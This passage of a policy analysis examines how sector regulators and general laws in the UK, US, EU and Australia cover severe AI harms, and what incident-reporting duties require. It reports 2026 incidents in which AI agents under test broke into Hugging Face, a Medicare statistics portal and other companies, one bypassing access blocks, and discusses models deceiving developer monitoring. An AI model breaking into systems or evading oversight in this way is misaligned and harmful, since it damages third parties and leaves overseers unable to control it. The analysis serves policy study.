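Australia is in a similar position. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which it defined to include advanced general-purpose models whose uses nobody could fully foresee. In the *National AI Plan* of December 2025, the government dropped the idea of a separate law and chose to rely on existing legislation and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them. Australia does have binding rules that affect general-purpose AI, but the online safety standard that Schwab and colleagues examined applies to suppliers of internet services, not to model developers. Both countries can therefore act against many harmful uses, but they depend on developers' cooperation when the danger comes from the model itself.

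### How far do US agencies address tail risks?

ONR's targets show that a sector regulator can take rare disasters seriously, but one example is little evidence about other regulators. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to measure how seriously each US federal agency takes such disasters. They wanted to find agencies that could serve as models for an AI regulator.

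Researchers drew up 20 main search terms for tail risks, such as "black swan", "catastrophic risk" and "low probability high consequence", and counted how often these terms and their variants appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations, the collected rules of all US federal agencies. To check the method, they asked two experts on regulation whether each term captured the idea of a tail risk. The experts gave the same answer only 46 per cent of the time, while two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance, was −0.12.

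Anderson-Samways and colleagues discarded the count, and the raw numbers show why. Of the 160 hits, 136 came from the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, because farmers can buy a policy called "catastrophic risk protection". Three more came from the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on employees' claims for lost property. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which exists largely to prevent rare disasters, had none. A word search would miss a target like ONR's, because a regulator can require odds of 1 in 10 million without using the term "tail risk".

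The remaining evidence comes from five interviews with academics and former officials who knew many agencies, and their opinions are too few and too conflicting to settle whether existing agencies address tail risks. Two interviewees said that no agency explicitly tries to deal with them. One of these two said the federal government had handled the dangers of large pandemics and solar storms badly, and the other thought that even agencies with a suitable mandate concentrate on average outcomes. But two interviewees said the Environmental Protection Agency does seek strong protection against tail risks, one said this of the Department of Homeland Security, and one said it of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

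The study's other five measures are more useful, but still only for choosing which agencies to examine more closely. They cover the number of restrictions an agency imposes, the share of its staff with doctorates, its fines on large companies, its use of risk assessment, and its use of methods for analysing uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency was in the top 5 per cent on all five, and several financial regulators also did well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission scored highly overall but was only average in its fines on large companies. Three of the measures (restrictions, risk assessment and uncertainty) rely on word counts in published rules, which are weak evidence of what officials do from day to day. At best, the results suggest that some agencies have the habits and staff needed to work on rare but severe risks.

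### What sectoral AI rules cover

Schwab and colleagues provide better evidence on what regulators have written about AI. They studied 19 countries and territories plus the European Union, none of which they consider home to a frontier developer. In June and July 2026, they read the original legal texts and recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing on a subject. An outside expert checked the results for each jurisdiction.

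Twenty-five of the 101 included documents govern a single sector, and these contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Only ten of the twenty jurisdictions have any sector-specific rules. Financial services has the most provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17 and criminal law with 12. The rest concern elections, courts, children's safety, health, cybersecurity and competition. Energy, transport and nuclear power are not among the nine sectors, although an AI failure in any of them could kill many people.

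That absence is less alarming than it looks, because the study included only documents that defined general-purpose AI in some form or responded to risks specific to it. This excludes the duty that TSB broke and a nuclear site licence, which both apply to any technology. The figures therefore understate how much existing law covers regulated companies' use of AI. They also leave out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules on weapons risks.

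Only 25 of the 97 sectoral provisions apply to providers, the companies that supply AI, and only four of those concern evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. Three of the four are Singaporean and one is British, and none is enforceable. The enforceable sectoral provisions concern systems already running inside a supervised organisation. Counting general duties as well would change little, since those also bind the bank or the plant operator, not the company that trained the model.

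Schwab and colleagues conclude that regulating AI by sector is faster and more enforceable but covers less. Their main evidence for these advantages is financial guidance. All five of the financial documents are soft law, yet 15 of their 21 provisions come from bodies with enforcement powers. An expert they interviewed on Chile said that the national consumer agency issued a recommendation on AI transparency, which industry at first resisted, and that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The same expert thought that sector authorities keep up with technology better than a legislature can, though somewhat less democratically. Both examples support the claim about speed. The support for the claim about enforcement is weaker, because the study recorded what powers each body holds but not whether anyone used them.

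Lawmakers can also extend regulators' reach. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and can now oversee them directly. UK supervisors gained comparable powers in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had still not designated any company, as the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). Such powers could help with simultaneous failure, because a supervisor could ask how many banks depend on one model and what they would do without it. They would help little against biological weapons, because a financial supervisor has no reason to ask what a bank's AI supplier has taught its model about viruses.

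### The case for defending downstream

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not regard this limited reach as a serious defect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, at the points where an attacker tries to do damage. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, because the difference lies in what the person does with the email. The email service can detect the suspicious link and the thousands of identical messages, and the victim's browser can block the fake website.

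A policy that depends on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands seems fragile, because every developer would have to succeed indefinitely, while a single leak or open-weight release would defeat it. Better defences protect people against every model, including foreign and future ones. Sector regulators already oversee many of the organisations that need these defences, including banks, hospitals and power companies. I think this is the strongest argument for sectoral regulation, since it would hold even if governments could regulate developers perfectly.

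Sector regulation works best where defenders get several chances to stop an attack. A bank can block a fraudulent payment after the phishing email has got through, and learn from it. With an engineered pathogen, the last good chance may be when a company supplies the DNA, and laboratory machines that print DNA on site could remove that chance unless their makers build in screening. After a release, only detection, protective equipment and vaccines remain, and people may die before these arrive. In a cyberattack on many organisations at once, thousands might have to install the same patch before the attacker reaches them, and some would have no regulator to make them do it quickly.

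When people lose control of an AI system, there may be no downstream point at which a regulator could act in time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had no deployer or customer for a sector regulator to supervise, and Hugging Face had to rely on its own security. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that companies have strong commercial reasons to keep control of their systems, because customers won't accept products that act unpredictably. That pressure is much weaker for a model that no customer has used than for a product on sale.

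## Which severe AI harms fall between sector regulators?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face fell outside sector regulation because OpenAI does not belong to a regulated sector and because it was testing the agents, not selling them. Either reason would have been enough. Even if OpenAI had needed a licence, a regulator that could inspect only products on sale would have had no power over the test. A legislature that wants to close a gap has to know why it exists, and gaps have at least six common causes.

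### Why gaps exist

Some companies have no sector regulator. In Britain, a laboratory that keeps certain dangerous pathogens has to notify the government, and the police can check its security. A company that trains a model to correct mistakes in virology procedures keeps no pathogens, so it has no such duty, even if its model might be very useful to a terrorist.

Many safety duties also apply only once a company sells a product or someone uses it. That is early enough for software that detects tumours, but too late for a model that can attack computer networks while its developer is still testing it. In *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Smakman and Davies (2024) found that AI companies in most UK sectors had few requirements or incentives to make their systems safe before people used them.

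A harm can also cross several sectors. An attack that cuts off a region's electricity would stop water pumps, hospital equipment and card payments, and different British authorities oversee these services. The energy regulator can make power companies prepare, but it isn't responsible for the patients who would die in a long blackout. The health authorities are responsible for those patients, but they can't order a power company to spend more on preventing blackouts. Central government plans for such emergencies, but that doesn't in itself give it power over a developer whose model helped to cause one.

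Firms can each look safe on their own yet share a risk of failing together. Suppose ten banks each have a 1 per cent chance in a given year that an AI system stops their payments. If they use systems that fail independently, the chance that at least half of the banks fail in the same year is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten use one model, and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 1 in 100. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year in both cases, so a supervisor who examines the banks one at a time would see no difference. A sudden outage would be obvious, but the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop's warning that correlated errors may instead spread gradually and become apparent only when someone compares firms.

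An authority may have the power to act but lack expertise or access. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has about 125 staff. The New Indian Express (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, considers that far too few. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. The EU could not yet enforce the act then. Since August it has been able to fine a company for blocking an evaluation, but it still needs people who can carry one out. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has the expertise but no legal power to examine a model.

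Finally, security exemptions can remove a case from civilian oversight. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If an armed force lost control of an AI agent it used for cyber operations, the AI Office would probably have no say, even if the agent damaged civilian hospitals. This is not necessarily a gap, since military commanders may have both a duty and the power to stop the agent, but outsiders would have little way of checking whether they do.

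New legislation can give regulators powers they lack, but it is not the right remedy for all of these problems. Regulators that lack expertise mostly need money, and solving the shared-model problem requires someone to compare firms.

### Older powers that already cover AI developers

A developer without a sector regulator must still obey general laws, and critics of the sectoral approach can easily overlook how much can be done under them.

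The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act make it a crime to break into someone else's computer, whatever industry the intruder works in. Police can seize equipment, and in the US a victim can also ask a court to order the intruder to stop. But legislators designed both laws for human hackers, and the main offences depend on what a person knew or intended. If an AI agent broke in without instructions, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the developer intended it. A second break-in after a clear warning would be easier to prosecute, but still hard. Neither law requires anyone to check a model beforehand.

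Export controls apply before harm occurs. The US Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and it can impose this on a single company by letter, without writing a general rule. But the controls cover only transfers to a foreign country or a foreign person, so a company that trains a dangerous model in California and uses it only there may not need a licence. They may also hinder oversight abroad. The New Indian Express reports that the EU's long wait to test Mythos followed US export-control orders, which suggests that controls that keep a model from attackers can also keep it from a friendly regulator.

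Britain has a less obvious power under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires every employer to protect the public, as well as its own staff, from risks its work creates, so far as is reasonably practicable. An inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can prohibit the activity before anyone gets hurt. The act doesn't exclude AI research, but an inspector would need grounds for believing that a training run could injure someone. Those grounds are hard to establish when nobody outside the company has measured the model's abilities. The act also doesn't cover purely financial damage.

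In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can investigate unfair or deceptive practices at almost any company, including AI developers.

The most useful existing power against simultaneous failure is oversight of banks' suppliers. In April 2026 the UK Treasury had still not designated any supplier for British supervisors to oversee, and Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The Treasury closed part of this practical gap in July, without a new statute, by designating Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses and Oracle's UK company (UK Government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge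 and Form3 in November (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*).

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Google is, but only because banks use its cloud services. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that oversight covers only the resilience of what a supplier provides to UK financial firms. The Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

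The US has had a similar power for much longer. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal banking agencies can examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. Congress wrote the act with bookkeeping and similar work in mind, so it is less clear that it covers every way a bank might use an AI model.

### Four severe harms in two countries

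The table shows how these powers apply to four severe harms, assuming the developer is in the country concerned. It leaves out US state laws on frontier developers, such as California's, which add some duties. Several entries depend on how a court would read an old statute.

| Harm | Who can demand information? | Who can require testing of the model? | Who can stop the activity before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
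| Weapons assistance, UK | Police, if they suspect a crime | Nobody | Police, by arresting the user; export officials, for transfers abroad |
| Weapons assistance, US | Police and the FBI, if they suspect a crime; the FTC and state attorneys general | No federal authority | Courts, if someone is preparing a weapon; the Commerce Department, for transfers abroad |
| Autonomous cyberattack, UK | Police; the victim's regulator, if it has one | Nobody | Police, if they learn of a planned attack |
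| Autonomous cyberattack, US | The FBI; the FTC and state attorneys general | No federal authority | Courts, if someone shows that an attack is coming |
| Correlated bank failure, UK | Financial supervisors | Financial supervisors, for the bank's use of it | Financial supervisors |
| Correlated bank failure, US | Federal banking agencies | Federal banking agencies, for the bank's use of it | Federal banking agencies |
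| Loss of control inside a developer, UK | Possibly health and safety inspectors | Nobody | Possibly health and safety inspectors |
| Loss of control inside a developer, US | The FTC and state attorneys general | No federal authority | Perhaps a court, at an attorney general's request |

For weapons assistance, the strongest powers apply to the user. Both countries make it a crime to develop a biological weapon, and US officials can ask a court to stop someone who is preparing to do so. With a warrant, police can also obtain the suspect's conversations with a chatbot. But all of this requires a suspect, and a user who asks careful questions and buys ordinary equipment may give the police no reason to look. The developer may be the only one able to notice, and no authority in the table can make it find out in advance whether its model would help such a person.

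Sector regulation covers some potential victims of cyberattacks better than others. In a joint statement on frontier AI, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told financial firms to consider automated defences that work about as fast as an AI attacker. A bank's supervisor can check whether the bank has done so. A small software company has no comparable supervisor, even though an attacker who gets into its product may also be able to reach the bank. Prosecutors can act against the attacker, but if the attacker is an AI agent that nobody directed, there may be no plan for the police to discover.

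Banks are the clearest success for existing regulators. In both countries the same supervisors can question a bank, make it test its AI systems and order it to stop using one that is unsafe. But they may not know how many banks depend on the same model. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, counts frontier AI providers among the shared suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms, according to the trade body UK Finance. It also warns that shutting down a shared service as a precaution could have the same effect. If a supervisor found a serious fault in a model that every large bank used, it would have to choose between leaving the model running and causing an outage. To avoid that choice, supervisors would have to make banks keep an alternative ready in advance.

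Of the harms in the table, loss of control of an AI system inside its developer has the weakest coverage. In Britain, a health and safety inspector might be able to intervene, but no inspector has a specific duty to look for dangerous AI models, so the gap remains. The data-protection regulator can question a company that trains on personal data, but would ask about privacy. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to order developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. This gave the US federal government a stronger source of information, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

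A British parliamentary inquiry reached a similar view of the UK's position. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including no statutory powers to examine models, weak controls on training and internal use, and no power to halt unsafe development. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee's list also covers compensation and whistleblower protection, which fall outside the definition of a gap used here.

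### The incidents of July 2026

Incidents that companies disclosed from July 2026 onwards provide a real test of the table. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had compromised its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face had therefore discovered the attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it.

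On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests. On 18 September Google announced that one of its Gemini models had also entered the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). These incidents were near misses compared with a catastrophe, but the companies' systems were actually breached.

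US authorities responded under general laws, mostly after the danger had passed. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it. In August a group of states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that it could test safely. Alabama's attorney general then opened an investigation under the state's consumer-protection laws. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that on 9 September Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents and answers to 16 questions for a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management.

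Alabama's case will show how broadly a state can apply a general law. OpenAI said most of the activity came from an internal research model that it did not intend to release. If that is right, no consumer had bought or used the model that did most of the damage. The state could argue that OpenAI misled customers about its safety practices, but this is an indirect way to regulate an experiment. The states' letter was a demand, not a court order. OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of its models, but that was its own decision.

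European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before making their own announcements, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. Constantin notes that her own outlet had not verified this account. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has confirmed that the office sent such requests, without naming the recipients.

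The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market. No court has settled how far this exemption reaches. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say that it leaves Europeans unprotected during development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, reads the Act more narrowly, as requiring developers to have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. On that view, a failed test would matter mainly as evidence about the models the company later sells.

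British ministers have responded with plans and requests. In October they announced changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Around the start of December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), though companies can still decline the offer.

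The incidents mostly confirm the table. No outside authority had to approve the tests, and none stopped them before the agents reached other organisations. The table may even overstate the power to stop an attack, because a court can't prevent something the developer hasn't noticed. But many authorities were able to start asking questions within two months, most of them using powers that have nothing to do with AI, which suggests that AI developers are already subject to some regulation.

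### What US federal documents discuss

A table of four scenarios depends heavily on which scenarios its author chose. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps more systematically. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Governance Mapping project had recorded which of 24 risks and 14 sectors were mentioned in each of 684 US federal documents about AI, dating from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. Hung and colleagues compared these records with a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5.

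Finance had the largest mismatch. Its median rating was 5, or "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. Yet in each of the study's seven risk domains, under 30 per cent of the documents mention finance. Even among documents that mention fraud and scams, only a fifth mention finance.

The mapping project also recorded whether a document discussed a risk in detail, meaning that it described specific measures against the risk, typically in at least a paragraph.

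| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |

Federal officials and legislators appear to have written much more about misuse and security than about loss of control. The row on cyberattacks and weapons is less certain because the study's appendix swaps the definitions of that category and fraud, probably through a printing error. If the definitions were also swapped during classification, the correct figures for weapons would be 62 detailed documents out of 160, a slightly lower share.

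These figures measure attention rather than legal protection. The collection includes bills that Congress never passed, and each counts as much as a major executive order. It also leaves out most general laws, even when they apply to AI. The detail in a document is a poor guide to its legal force, because a detailed document may be impossible to enforce and a single sentence in an old statute may give an agency all the power it needs. The classification adds some uncertainty because the mapping project used a language model, chosen after comparing several models with human experts on only six documents.

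The comparison with the experts' ratings is even looser, because a vulnerability score and a share of documents have no common scale. A bill about military AI need not mention banks, however vulnerable they are. Hung and colleagues therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of a gap.

Finance shows why that caution is necessary. The Bank Service Company Act does not mention AI, so the study's collection excludes it. This makes finance look neglected, although a correlated bank failure is the harm in the earlier table that US regulators have most power to prevent. The low count for interacting agents is more worrying, because no comparable older law assigns a federal agency to supervise them. The study's documents predate the Hugging Face attack, which involved interacting agents, so officials may have written more about this risk since then.

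## Would regulators learn of warning signs in time?

Officials know about the Hugging Face attack because the victim made it public. To act before the next attack, they would have to hear about failures that did little or no harm, which often only the company involved knows about.

The US aviation industry learned the value of such reports from a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

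The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, helps airlines learn of such warnings from one another. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, the US space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. This confidential system supplements a compulsory one, under which airlines must notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents.

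Near misses are the main data on rare harms because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose AI agents break out of a test environment once a year on average, and one break-out in a hundred leads to a disaster. The chance of a disaster is then about 1 per cent a year, and it would take about 300 years without a disaster to rule out a risk that high. An official who heard of every break-out could rule it out after only three years without one, because at an average of one break-out a year, the chance of three years with none is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. If companies reported only one break-out in ten, it would take thirty years without a report.

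This shortcut requires some idea of how often a break-out turns into a disaster, which near misses alone can't provide. But near misses do show which safeguard failed, and knowing that may be enough to fix it.

### What a reporting duty needs

Schwab and colleagues look for four elements in a reporting duty: an addressee (who receives the report), a trigger (the event that activates the duty), a period for reporting, and a consequence for failing to report.

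A duty to report warning signs can fail if it lacks a named recipient, a clear trigger, a deadline or a penalty. If the law doesn't say whom to notify, a company may write to an office that can't act on the message or doesn't read it. If the trigger is vague, one company will report an event that another treats as a software bug. Without a deadline, a company can always say that it is still investigating, and without a penalty, it may decide to stay silent to avoid embarrassment.

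A company that misses a 72-hour reporting deadline has plainly broken the rule, but if the rule requires reporting only "without undue delay", the regulator would have to argue about how much delay was undue. Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can breach a duty that has no stated period. This is too strong, since a regulator could hardly accept a year's silence as reporting "without undue delay".

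The table compares six sets of rules. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 is California's 2025 law on frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act is a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Trigger | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights law | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Fines |
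| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | AI Office | The same harms | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| Code of Practice | AI Office | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | None of its own |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Penalties up to $1 million |
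| RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services | The same as in SB 53 | 72 hours | Penalties up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Korean financial guidelines | Financial supervisor | An AI incident that could become a systemic risk has occurred or may occur | "Immediately" | None |

Article 73 has the most complete set of elements, but it probably applies to little yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. Article 55 is more relevant to frontier models. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) criticises the EU for sending reports under the two articles to different bodies, and finds no mandate to combine or publish them. The 2026 amendment sends some providers' Article 73 reports to the AI Office, which should reduce the problem.

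The US penalties are small for companies of this size. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the maximum penalties listed in the table. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing past runs for incidents, so California's maximum fine would pay for about two days of this review. A public finding that a developer had hidden an incident might hurt the company more than the fine.

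### Triggers that wait for harm

Nearly all the deadlines in the table start only after harm has occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared SB 53 with the EU regime and identified this as a weakness of both. A developer may see that its model has helped a user with a biological weapon, or that someone has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but it usually can't see whether harm follows. If the law requires confirmed harm, the developer can lawfully say nothing while there is still time to prevent it.

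For example, California's rule, as quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues quote a version that adds property damage. Under either version, a criminal group could copy a frontier model and the developer would not have to tell the state until the group had used it to cause one of the listed harms.

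SB 53 has one reporting trigger that doesn't require harm, which is a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The clause could catch an early sign of loss of control, but the developer decides whether the risk has grown enough to report.

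New York's shorter deadline does not solve this problem, because lawmakers adopted California's definition when they amended the RAISE Act. The final law therefore covers fewer warning signs than the version the legislature passed in 2025, which included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or someone stealing its weights, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

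Gomez and colleagues propose requiring companies to report some events before any harm occurs. They argue this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. International health rules already require countries to report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, whether or not the disease has spread.

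The EU and US rules also treat each incident separately. By contrast, Gomez and colleagues note that EU financial firms must assess computer failures with the same root cause together. A hundred small intrusions by agents from one developer could reveal a serious fault in how it trains or contains them, but each could fall below SB 53's reporting threshold.

Korea's financial guidelines have the broadest reporting trigger in the table, since a financial company should report an incident that "may occur". But the guidelines are voluntary and apply only to financial companies, so a developer that noticed the danger first would have no duty to report it under them. Korea's general AI law created no channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft rule for operators of high-performance AI may fill part of this gap.

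### Few countries have a complete duty

Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Nineteen of them state no consequence for failing to report. Only three include both a defined period and a consequence; two of these are EU rules, and the third applies to Brazil's courts.

Outside the EU, no AI provider in the sample currently has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Two of them, France and Germany, rely on EU law, but the other eight have no such law to rely on. The UK and Australia have each published more than 40 provisions on the study's four subjects, but only two in each country concern incident reporting.

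None of the twenty jurisdictions imposes a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's Code of Practice defines a near miss but leaves the developer to decide whether one has materially undermined the safety case for the model. If it has, the AI Office may learn of the near miss through an update to the developer's safety documents rather than an incident report.

A government might hope that its general laws on data breaches and cyberattacks, which the study left out, would alert regulators to warning signs. Some governments have deliberately directed AI reports to such existing channels. The regulator already has an inbox, staff and legal powers, and companies know where to send reports. Eight of the 27 provisions use an existing channel, although seven of the eight are soft law.

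The drawback of relying on existing reporting channels is that they cover only the events they were designed for. EU data-protection law, for example, normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. But a developer might discover that its model has given a stranger workable instructions for making a pathogen, without any leak of personal data, interruption of service or suspicious payment. Data-protection, cybersecurity and money-laundering rules might then not require a report, even though this could be the most dangerous event the company has ever seen.

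Governments can keep existing reporting channels and change which events trigger a report. Schwab and colleagues cite Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, which tells firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. India has added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that organisations should report to its cybersecurity agency within six hours. These changes are useful, but they concern misuse that a financial or cybersecurity authority would recognise, so neither would lead anyone to report the pathogen instructions.

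### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The agent got around the portal's access blocks and read files that were not public.

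Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November show when officials knew. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the main dates, in Australian time, were:

- 19 June: the agent gets into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.
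- 11 September: the agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: they confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

A reporting deadline would have shortened this delay, but only the part after OpenAI recorded the incident. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, and for up to 54 of those days it had the records but had not noticed the break-in. A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August, when it recorded the incident, would have brought the notice forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by 14. A duty to report therefore needs a duty to monitor alongside it.

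OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now watches training runs in real time, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said this had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of a single case, but it suggests that real-time monitoring could have avoided most of the 83 days.

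The Australian government could not report the intrusion into its health portal because its systems had not detected it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said investigators would examine why those systems had failed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the intrusion might have gone unnoticed without OpenAI's email.

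No existing reporting duty appears to have required earlier notice. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. This view suits the companies, but the structure of Australian law supports it. The main duties to report data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure fall on the organisation that holds the data or runs the system, not on the intruder. Lawmakers had no reason to expect intruders to report themselves. Since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patients' records, a rule triggered by access to personal data might not have led to a report anyway.

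Foreign law would probably not have helped either. Nobody died or was injured, so most of SB 53's triggers did not apply. The remaining trigger requires that the agent deceived OpenAI's own monitoring, and no public evidence shows that it did. If it had, the report would have gone to California's emergency office, which has no duty to protect an Australian portal. The harms listed in the EU's AI Act did not occur. The Code of Practice's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest to applying, but it is voluntary, and Albanese called the direct consequences minor.

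The case is useful as a warning because its consequences were minor. The agent entered the portal 27 days before Hugging Face disclosed its much larger intrusion. Earlier discovery might not have prevented that attack, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to check what its other agents could reach, much as United's near miss could have helped TWA.

The Australian government announced in November that it would make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The announcement goes further than the recommendation the government accepted, which was only to consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time. As of early December 2026, an AI company in OpenAI's position could still decide for itself when to tell the government.

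### Too many reports, too little secrecy, and self-judgement

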